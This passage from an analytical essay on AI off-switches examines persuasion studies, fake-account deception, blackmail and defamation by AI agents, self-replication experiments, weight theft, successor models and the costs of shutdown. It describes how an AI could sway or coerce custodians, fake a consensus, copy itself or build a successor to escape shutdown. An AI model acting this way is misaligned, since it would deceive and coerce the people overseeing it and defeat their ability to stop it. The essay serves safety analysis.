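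Custodians are sometimes right to listen to an honest argument against using the switch. If the alarm is false, changing their minds will save a useful system. The danger is that they can't tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive.

### How well AI persuades people

In written conversation, the best chatbots now persuade people better than human experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

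The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and the AI by about 14 points more. Forty-three debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, after which they reached 9.7 points. No individual persuader's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

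The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied. A custodian's impression that the AI is honest is therefore poor evidence of its honesty.

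Developers can also make a model more persuasive on purpose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models less accurate.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A much smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found that a chatbot still influenced about 50 people's moral judgments after two weeks, though the result was barely statistically significant.

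Persuasion is also much weaker when the AI has to hide it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against their user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation that moved opinion by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

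The effect was small partly because four in ten people with the secretly instructed chatbot never saw it mention basic income. But people whose ordinary conversations gave it more chances to do so were no more persuaded, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. They also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did, and were less willing to keep using it.

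### From strangers to custodians

The people in these studies were talking about public policy with little at stake, whereas a custodian would have a duty to perform, training, written instructions and a reason to distrust the AI's advice about its own shutdown. That should make custodians harder to persuade, but nobody has measured by how much. In the debating experiments, knowing more about the topic protected people only slightly. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among the less informed. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

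The effect fades, which is reassuring about elections but hardly about emergencies, because a custodian who believes the AI for half an hour may miss the only chance to stop it. The experiment closest to a custodian's choice measured an action instead of an opinion, though the action was a small donation, which is still very different from abandoning a duty. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

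The two kinds of experiment suggest that the danger depends on what custodians discuss with the AI. When they only check its answers to other people's questions, it has to influence them in passing, as the secretly instructed chatbot did. But if they ask it to explain suspicious behaviour, as they are most likely to do in an emergency, they give it the long, focused conversation in which AI persuades best.

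People worried that an AI could talk its way past its overseers long before chatbots could argue well. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, set out to refute the claim that people could safely keep a superintelligence in a box and just talk to it. He played the AI in a text chat of at least two hours, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could win by refusing to let it out. His first two gatekeepers both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

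The AI-box games are more useful as history than as evidence about machines. A human played the AI, the gatekeepers were volunteers who knew that no real AI would escape, and Yudkowsky never published the transcripts, so nobody can check what persuaded those who gave in. Five games are also too few to estimate how often people give in. The games tested a different decision as well, because a gatekeeper keeps the AI contained by doing nothing, while a custodian who does nothing leaves it running. An AI may therefore be able to avoid shutdown just by creating enough doubt to make custodians wait.

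### Deception in the UK test

An AI can also corrupt the information people use to decide. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on a hacking challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, nine of which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, spotted the danger and posted a warning. Reuters (2026) reports that two accounts, both run by the AI, then argued in detail that he was wrong. One had submitted the code, and the other appeared to belong to an engineer in Germany.

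Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his suspicions and did not withdraw them, and the project's maintainer rejected the code. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

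The circumstances were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards against misuse. Constantin (2026) adds in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that mistaken instructions ruled out the intended solution, which made the challenge very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. But nobody had told the AI to deceive anyone, and AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the right instructions.

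It is also unclear what the AI believed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Asking an AI whether its plans are safe may therefore reveal little about what it will do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the episode a serious failure of alignment. Constantin reports that newer Claude models began the same attack far less often in replays.

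The AI wasn't trying to avoid shutdown, and the maintainer only had to decline a change to some software. But an invented second opinion could also be used on the custodians of an off-switch. A quorum protects against one person's error because the others can disagree. If custodians consult outside experts online, the AI could pose as some of them, and a false consensus might win over several custodians at once. Demir's check worked because it came from a source the AI in the test did not control.

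### Threats and bribes

In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude learned from company e-mails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It often threatened to reveal the affair. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic has since traced this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and that Anthropic says newer models no longer do it. That is encouraging for this scenario, but less so for threats that nobody has tested for.

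A milder form of coercion has happened outside a laboratory. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used charting program, and a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. Anthropic's summer 2026 account of its research on such behaviour describes how the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Shambaugh didn't give in. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*.

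The evidence on bribery is less direct, but an AI that manages money could pay a custodian, and one that does medical research could offer to work on a disease that a custodian's relative has. Theft by bank staff was one of the main causes of the cash-machine losses that Anderson studied, so designers shouldn't assume that everyone they trust with a key will refuse a bribe.

The AI could send the same argument to every custodian, but it would usually have to tailor a threat or bribe to each one. To keep five custodians from acting, it would need to find something that each of them fears or wants, and any of the five could report the approach. A threat against something they all care about, such as their city, would not need tailoring, but it would also show them that the AI is dangerous.

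### Attachment without persuasion

People can become reluctant to turn off an AI even if it has never argued for its survival. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with the more capable GPT-5. Many users objected, and some described it as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Some of them campaigned to keep it, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

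The first withdrawal shows that users' affection for a model can reverse a company's decision within days, even if the company's own leaders don't share that affection, but the second shows that a company can hold out. In both cases OpenAI was retiring an old product, not responding to an emergency, and it could give way in August because a delay did it little harm. Users might accept the loss more readily if they believed the model was dangerous, but people who regard an AI as a friend may be slow to believe that.

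Custodians could develop similar feelings if they worked with the AI every day. In the basic-income experiment, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks, before the researchers told it to argue about basic income. The change is small, and Velez and colleagues paid people to use the chatbot, but a custodian's job could last for years.

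### Whether the AI's own interests count

A more principled reason to refuse is that shutdown might wrong the AI. If an AI can have experiences or interests, shutting it down may be bad for it, as death is for a person or an animal. Nobody knows whether current systems have either. But someone who sees even a small chance that they do might think it should count against shutdown, especially if the operator wants to shut down thousands of copies.

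Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retiring it. It cited safety as well as welfare, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic also says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

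Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he warned that systems which merely seem conscious would lead people to campaign for AI rights. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026) reports that he now calls protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because a model that learns in training that its welfare matters would be very hard to control.

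The disagreement over whether AIs have moral status matters less in an emergency than it seems. People may restrain a human, whose moral status nobody doubts, to stop him from killing others. An AI with the same status would have no stronger claim to keep running while it endangered people. Its welfare would be a reason to stop it in the gentlest way that works, and pausing it with its weights intact takes away much less than deleting it.

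This is awkward for cryptographic off-switches that work by destroying a key. They are valuable because nobody can undo them, but that also makes them the closest to killing the AI, if an AI can die. Keeping a spare copy of the key would ease a custodian's conscience, but someone could then use it to bring the AI back. Suleyman's concern also applies to the custodians themselves. An AI could plead for its life whether or not it had anything to lose, and they could not check which was true. It would be better for them to decide how much weight to give such a plea before they hear one.

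### Nine custodians and one argument

Splitting a key among several people helps most when their mistakes are independent. Suppose nine custodians each hold one share of a key, and the AI needs five shares to keep running. To stop the AI for good, five custodians must destroy their shares, leaving only four, so the switch fails if five refuse.

Suppose that each refuses with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of them refuse is

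C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. Adding up the results for k = 5 to k = 9 gives 0.0196, so the switch fails about 2% of the time. Each custodian is quite unreliable, but the group is not.

Now suppose that the AI also has one argument with a 15% chance of convincing all nine. If it doesn't convince them, they decide independently as before. The chance of failure becomes

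0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0196 = 0.167,

or about 17%.

Some of this increase comes from giving everyone an extra reason to refuse. A fairer comparison keeps each custodian's overall chance of refusing at 20%, with the shared argument accounting for 15 of those 20 percentage points. The switch then fails 15% of the time, more than seven times as often as it would if each custodian had the same 20% chance of refusing but decided independently.

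A higher quorum doesn't solve this. If eight of the nine shares were needed to run the AI, independent custodians would fail only about once in 50,000 emergencies, but the shared argument would still succeed 15% of the time.

The figures of 20% and 15% are illustrations, since nobody has measured either. But they show that what custodians have in common can matter more than how many there are. Nine people who read the same answers from the AI, get the same briefing from its operator and look at the same dashboard are in some ways closer to one person with nine keys. A lie or an honest mistake in the briefing would mislead them all. Choosing custodians from nine countries wouldn't help much if they all relied on that briefing.

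### Keeping some custodians away from the AI

The most direct remedy is to have some custodians who never talk to the AI or read what it writes. Suppose only two of the nine see its output, and the argument has the same 15% chance of convincing both. If it does, the switch fails only if at least three of the other seven also refuse, which has a probability of about 15%. The overall chance of failure falls from 17% to about 4%, provided the two don't pass the argument on to the rest.

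As it stands, Hedderich's design can't keep the people who hold the switch from talking with the AI, because a quorum of them has to take part in every question and answer. A designer could give the daily work to one group and the power to destroy the key to another, but the second group would then need its own way to learn about danger. Measurements such as network traffic would suit this better than a summary of the AI's explanations. AISI's staff found the July incident through such a signal and stopped the runs without first having to win an argument with the model. Different custodians could rely on different monitors, so one corrupted source would not mislead everyone.

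Some people will still have to read the AI's output, because traffic data won't reveal subtly harmful advice. They could limit the output's length and speed. Under such limits, the AI in the debating experiments was no more persuasive than a coached debater. It was still as persuasive as the best humans, so the limits are only a partial defence, and they would also slow down useful work.

Rules fixed in advance also protect custodians, because the argument over when to act takes place while the AI has less influence over it. A rule might require them to act within ten minutes if two separate monitors report an unauthorised connection, whatever explanation anyone offers. OpenAI's 30-minute rule partly does this, but staff could still be persuaded during those 30 minutes, and a clever AI might supply the evidence of a false alarm. Staff could require that the evidence come from a source the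 AI cannot alter.

A rule that ignores all explanations will sometimes stop a harmless system. That mistake is much easier to accept if the rule triggers a pause instead of destroying the key. A pause also removes most of the moral objection, and the AI can't argue while it is paused. People who are fond of it can still argue for it, but the custodians will have time to examine the evidence without the AI influencing them.

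Designers can also change what happens when custodians hesitate. If stopping the AI means destroying shares, hesitation helps to keep it running. Designers could instead require five of nine custodians to renew its permission every day, so that it stops if too many of them hesitate. The AI needs five people on its side under either rule, but with daily renewal it has to persuade them to act. However, people who approve the same request every morning may stop thinking about it, much as the bank managers in Anderson's study handed both halves of a key to the engineer.

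## Whether copies and successors survive the shutdown

Suppose five of the nine custodians destroy their shares within minutes, and the AI in the operator's data centre stops. Other copies of it may still be running elsewhere, along with different AIs that share its goals and ordinary programs it started. Each cryptographic design can stop some of these but not others.

The most common survivors are authorised copies. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox notes, and developers keep backups. These copies are dangerous mainly when somebody forgets one, as OpenAI did with the version it didn't stop until 29 July. There may also be copies outside the operator's control, because someone stole the weights or the AI copied itself. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, may have similar abilities. The AI may also have trained a successor. Ordinary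 software and hired people may keep following the AI's instructions after it is gone, as when a trading program keeps trading or a contractor keeps shipping goods.

| What may still be running | Does destroying the key to encrypted weights stop it? | Does a hidden shutdown command stop it? | Do licensed chips stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised copy or backup | Yes, if it can't run without that key | Yes, if the command still works | Yes, once its licences run out |
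| Stolen weights | Yes, unless the thief got them decrypted or has the key | Only if the copy reads the command and nobody has disabled it | Only if the thief uses licensed chips |
| Copy the AI made of itself | Yes, unless the AI got at decrypted weights or the key | Only if the copy reads the command and the AI hasn't disabled it | Only on licensed chips |
| Open-weight model of similar ability | No | No | Only on licensed chips |
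| Successor | No | No, unless it inherited the command | Only on licensed chips |
| Ordinary software and hired people | No | No | No, apart from software that needs licensed chips |

The table holds only if each design works as intended, which nobody has yet shown for a large model. Encryption and the hidden command are tied to one model, while a licence is tied to the hardware and stops whatever is running on it.

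The hidden command has an advantage over the other designs because it travels with the weights, so even a thief with decrypted weights and unlicensed chips has a copy that contains it. The operator could shut down that copy without finding it, by publishing the codeword wherever the AI was likely to read it. But publishing it would also let anyone shut down the authorised copies, and a thief who controls what the stolen copy reads could keep the codeword out.

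Cryptography offers little help in stopping software and people still working for the AI after a shutdown. An operator needs a record of every program the AI has started, every payment it has scheduled and everyone it has hired, so that staff can stop them one by one. Giving the AI's programs passwords that expire after a day would cut off some of those missing from the record.

### How well AI can copy itself

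The UK government's AI Security Institute measures this ability with RepliBench, 20 tests of skills that a model would need to spread across the internet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and to keep their access afterwards.

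To escape, an AI has to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing, so a 60% average on separate tasks doesn't give it a 60% chance of escape. With four stages and a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). But over five independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about half the time, unless a failed attempt alerted someone.

The tests are also simpler than the real world. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate outside the laboratory, or that it would try. The institute had seen no model attempt it unprompted, but its findings only cover models released up to October 2025. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's servers without being told to, although they were trying to get a better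 test score, not to survive.

Later experiments suggest that models are gaining the skills they lacked. According to the website Live in the Future, the research group Palisade Research found that leading models' success rate at hacking remote computers and copying themselves rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Such a rate depends heavily on how well the target computers are defended.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (October 2026) examined whether an AI could spread without a data centre by testing small models on cheap internet-connected devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI running on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes another of the experiments, in which the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter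 model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $825 in total. The model ran, but slowly.

In the other, they built a simulated network of eight machines, placed an AI program on one of them, and told it to copy itself to the rest and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They improved when earlier copies left notes for later ones, with success at the setup task rising from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

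Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, thinks the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Nolan quotes him objecting that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps.

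The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) includes another objection, that the controlling model ran elsewhere. This objection is the most damaging on the question of shutdown, because if the model that does the copying is too big for the devices it copies to, people can stop the spread by stopping that model. The experiments therefore show that the separate parts exist, but they do not yet show a small AI that can spread by itself.

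Such an AI would spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. At three days per doubling, one device would become a million in 60 days, so defenders would have far more time to respond than Knight Capital had. Removing the AI would be harder, because owners of television boxes rarely install security updates and no company controls all of the devices. To make the number of infected devices fall, defenders would have to clean more than half of them every three days, and a single missed device could start the process again.

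### Open-weight models and agents that change models

The most capable models are hard to hide. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, so they have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. This protection weakens as smaller models, which anyone can download, catch up in capability.

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four months on a general index of benchmarks and by eight months on a measure of how long a task a model can complete. It suggests the two figures may differ because developers who are behind tune their models to popular benchmarks, or because open models are worse at long tasks. The eight-month figure is more relevant to an AI that has to operate alone for days. Both figures date from late 2025, and the institute was unsure whether the gap was still shrinking.

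Shutting down a closed model may therefore keep its abilities from the public for less than a year. That can still be worthwhile, because an open model with the same abilities doesn't have the closed model's goals, plans or stolen passwords, and somebody would have to put it to the same use.

The difference between a copy and a successor is less clear for an agent. An agent consists of a model together with its instructions, its notes and the accounts it can use, and most of that is ordinary text that another model can read. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that the testing lab Irregular observed an agent changing its underlying model without being told to. An agent that did this would leave behind any shutdown command in the old model's weights, and destroying the old model's key would not affect it. To stop an agent, operators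 have to stop the model, revoke the agent's accounts and secure its notes.

### Stolen weights

Hedderich argues that encryption makes stolen weights useless. This is also the best answer to the worry about escaped copies, since an AI that copied its own encrypted weights to a server abroad would gain nothing. The operator wouldn't have to find the copy or even know it existed.

The weights have to be usable somewhere for the AI to work. With ordinary encrypted storage, a thief or an AI that gains control of a running machine can copy the decrypted weights from the machine's memory, and destroying the key later won't disable that copy. Hedderich's design never decrypts the weights, but it has to decrypt the answers. Someone who can get questions approved can use the AI without stealing it, and can also train another model to imitate its answers. The imitation would probably be worse than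 the original, but it would run without the key and at full speed.

There is little public evidence about weight theft, because a developer may never notice that someone has made a copy and has little reason to announce it. In one well-known case, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023. The weights appeared on a public forum about a week later, presumably because someone with permission had passed them on. Encryption would not have prevented this, because the researchers needed usable weights.

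In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got deep into the company's network and read secrets before anyone stopped them. This is only indirect evidence about security at a leading AI company, because reading secrets isn't the same as copying a model's weights, but it shows that a developer can't rule out its own models as possible thieves.

The largest models are slow to copy, which gives developers a simpler defence. At one byte per parameter, 5 trillion parameters fill 5 terabytes. Copying them over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 11 hours. If the developer limits all outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, copying takes 46 days, and security staff could notice the steady traffic. The limit can't be zero, because the AI has to send out its answers. A thief would then need at least 63 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run the model, and chip licences could make those chips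 harder to use. These measures don't protect a small model, which fits on a memory stick.

### Successors

Aaronson objected to his own failsafe because an AI could train a second AI without the hidden command. Encryption has the same weakness, since a successor has different weights and destroying the first model's key doesn't lock them. Developers who don't check whether the AI has built a successor may destroy the key and believe that the shutdown is complete.

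Some designs make a successor harder to create. Under Hedderich's scheme, the AI can't send out a training program unless a quorum of custodians decrypts it, although they might not recognise what the program is for. Chip licences would restrict the hardware for training a successor. If the licences applied to particular weights, as Petrie suggests for later versions, an unapproved successor would not get one.

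The AI may also have reasons not to build a successor. Its makers failed to give it exactly the goals they wanted, and it would face the same problem with an AI it trained. If it got the training slightly wrong, it would create a rival, perhaps a more capable one. An AI that wanted to preserve its goals might therefore prefer to copy itself exactly, and encryption and hidden commands have some chance of stopping an exact copy.

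A simple model shows when this hesitation would disappear. Let p be the chance that people shut the AI down if it builds nothing, and q the chance that a successor would share its goals. Assume that a faithful successor always escapes and achieves those goals, that an unfaithful one always ruins them, and that the AI achieves them itself if nobody shuts it down. Building a successor is then the better choice for the AI when

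q > 1 − p.

An AI with a 10% chance of being shut down needs to be more than 90% confident in a successor to have reason to build it, but at a 90% chance it needs only 10% confidence. So a better off-switch gives the AI a stronger motive to build a successor that it doesn't trust. Real cases would be less clear-cut, because the successor could fail and people could catch the AI building it, which would make shutdown more likely. Still, the harder the switch is to defeat, the more closely designers need to watch what the AI trains.

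Hesitation also offers less protection if AI gets better at AI research, because an AI that understood training well could be more confident about the result. An AI that helps its developer build the next model wouldn't need secret chips. It could try to influence a successor that the company was already paying for, and the company would then give that successor a key and a licence.

### Stopping copies everywhere at once

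Stopping copies that have spread around the world may require measures much blunter than a cryptographic key. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three such measures for an extreme case in which an AI has spread or is about to spread worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It considers only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

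The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be better shielded than the power grid that people depend on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this option is probably not viable.

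Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but the network has no central switch. Vermeer considered disrupting the system that directs traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically cutting connections. American organisations run most of the directory's central servers, so the United States could most easily act against those servers. But other computers keep copies of the directory, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and some traffic would still get through.

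Shutting down the internet would cause enormous harm, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants all use it. It would also only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise that work without the internet.

The last option is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs, while "hunter/killer" programs would find its copies and delete them. The defenders would have an advantage in hardware, since they could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to use whatever machines it could find. But a hunter/killer program independent enough to win might be as hard to control as the rogue AI.

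Vermeer would ideally give the vermin their own kill switch, but warns that the rogue AI might discover it and use it against them. If the vermin obeyed only a digitally signed stop command, the rogue AI could not forge it even after taking one of them apart, though it might find some other way to disable them.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. He thinks the AI programs are somewhat more promising than the other two options, though highly speculative. He therefore emphasizes preventing such an outbreak and agreeing on plans with other countries beforehand.

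His pessimism applies to the worst case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and noted that they would probably be better whenever people can identify the targets. People could often locate a copy of a very large model because it needs a lot of specialised hardware. Small models on millions of household devices would be much harder to locate, but also less capable.

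Local measures depend on knowing what to look for. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source of the attack emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it. Using a cryptographic off-switch also requires knowing the source. In July, nobody could have known whose key to destroy until OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own.

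## Whether operators can afford to switch the AI off

An operator may leave an AI running because too many people rely on it, even if the operator knows which AI to stop, the switch reaches every copy, and nobody has fooled or threatened the custodians. Such dependence can develop without any adversary.

### How the cost of stopping rises

In the first year that a group of hospitals uses an AI to order medicines, pharmacists check its orders and the old ordering system still works, so staff could take over within an hour. Because the AI does well, the hospitals stop paying for the old system and don't replace pharmacists who retire, and new staff never learn to place an order by hand. Each step saves money, and nobody thinks of it as a decision about the off-switch. After five years the switch still works, but using it would leave wards without drugs.

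Skills can also fade while people stay in their jobs. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have caused the drop, but the doctors were experienced and their detection rate fell within months.

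The earlier formula for false alarms counted the cost of stopping only when the alarm was false. That suits a research test, but a hospital without its ordering system suffers whether or not the alarm is genuine. If p is the chance that the suspicion is correct, H the harm that stopping would then prevent, and C the cost of stopping in either case, a shutdown is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

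Suppose the hospitals suspect an error that would do $50 million of harm, and need a day to check. In the first year, a day without the AI costs $100,000, so stopping it is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.2%. By the fifth year, a day costs $20 million, and the chance must be above 40%. If the check then takes three days, stopping costs $60 million, which is more than the harm from the error. The hospitals would have to look for the fault while the AI kept running, as Knight Capital's staff did.

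An AI that handles more work can also do more damage, so H may rise along with C and leave the threshold unchanged. But the operator bears only part of the harm. A company that bears the full cost of an outage but only a tenth of the damage to everyone else will wait for ten times as much suspicion as it should before switching the AI off.

Fines can offset some of the financial incentive to keep an AI running. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the bill before Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, with fines of up to $20 million a day for a company that refused. A company that would lose more than that by stopping might prefer to pay.

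C also depends on the kind of switch. A one-hour pause leaves the hospitals without the AI for an hour, while destroying the only key to its weights takes the AI away permanently. As dependence grows, the most drastic switches are therefore the first to become too disruptive to use.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to cut off every user of Fable 5 before many people could have come to depend on it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the script stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic restored general access on 1 July.

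The government acted because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that many less capable models could find the same weaknesses. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

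Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, complained that a foreign government had switched off the world's most advanced AI. In a post quoted by CXM (2026), he wrote that British researchers had been studying it, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. The disruption was probably bearable because these organisations were still trying it out. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few organisations could have dismissed staff or scrapped older systems because of it. Anthropic's other models also kept working, and Willison received an error message with an instruction to use one of them, Opus 4.8.

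The same order would have caused more disruption two years after release. A regulator with doubts about a new model therefore has a reason to act early, while stopping it causes little disruption, even though the evidence is weakest then.

The American officials who gave the order also bore little of the harm it caused abroad. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the episode as a step towards normalizing such cut-offs, and calls for more European autonomy. Customers who take that advice will be less exposed to a foreign off-switch, so the switch will stop less of the world's AI.

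### Seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

The US military had much longer to come to rely on an AI. Anthropic's Claude was the first model approved for classified networks, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

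The talks failed, and on 27 February President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon got six months to phase them out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). Six months is longer than a government would normally want to keep a supplier it thinks endangers national security. Less than two weeks earlier, however, an official had admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

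Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline then slipped from 27 August to 2 September and, after a nearly identical second memo restarted the countdown, to 29 September. The Air Force took a month and a half to turn that memo into an order of less than a page. The first memo also allowed exemptions for critical operations with "no viable alternative", according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

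Installing another model takes minutes and accounted for little of the delay. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining people who had learned to rely on Claude would take much longer. In March, Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Maven, the Palantir system the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude. Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude, because software they had bought from one company might rely on Anthropic through another.

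In March, some Pentagon users predicted that replacing Claude could take 18 months. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that by 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael put the move at about 90% complete. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, a little over seven months after the order.

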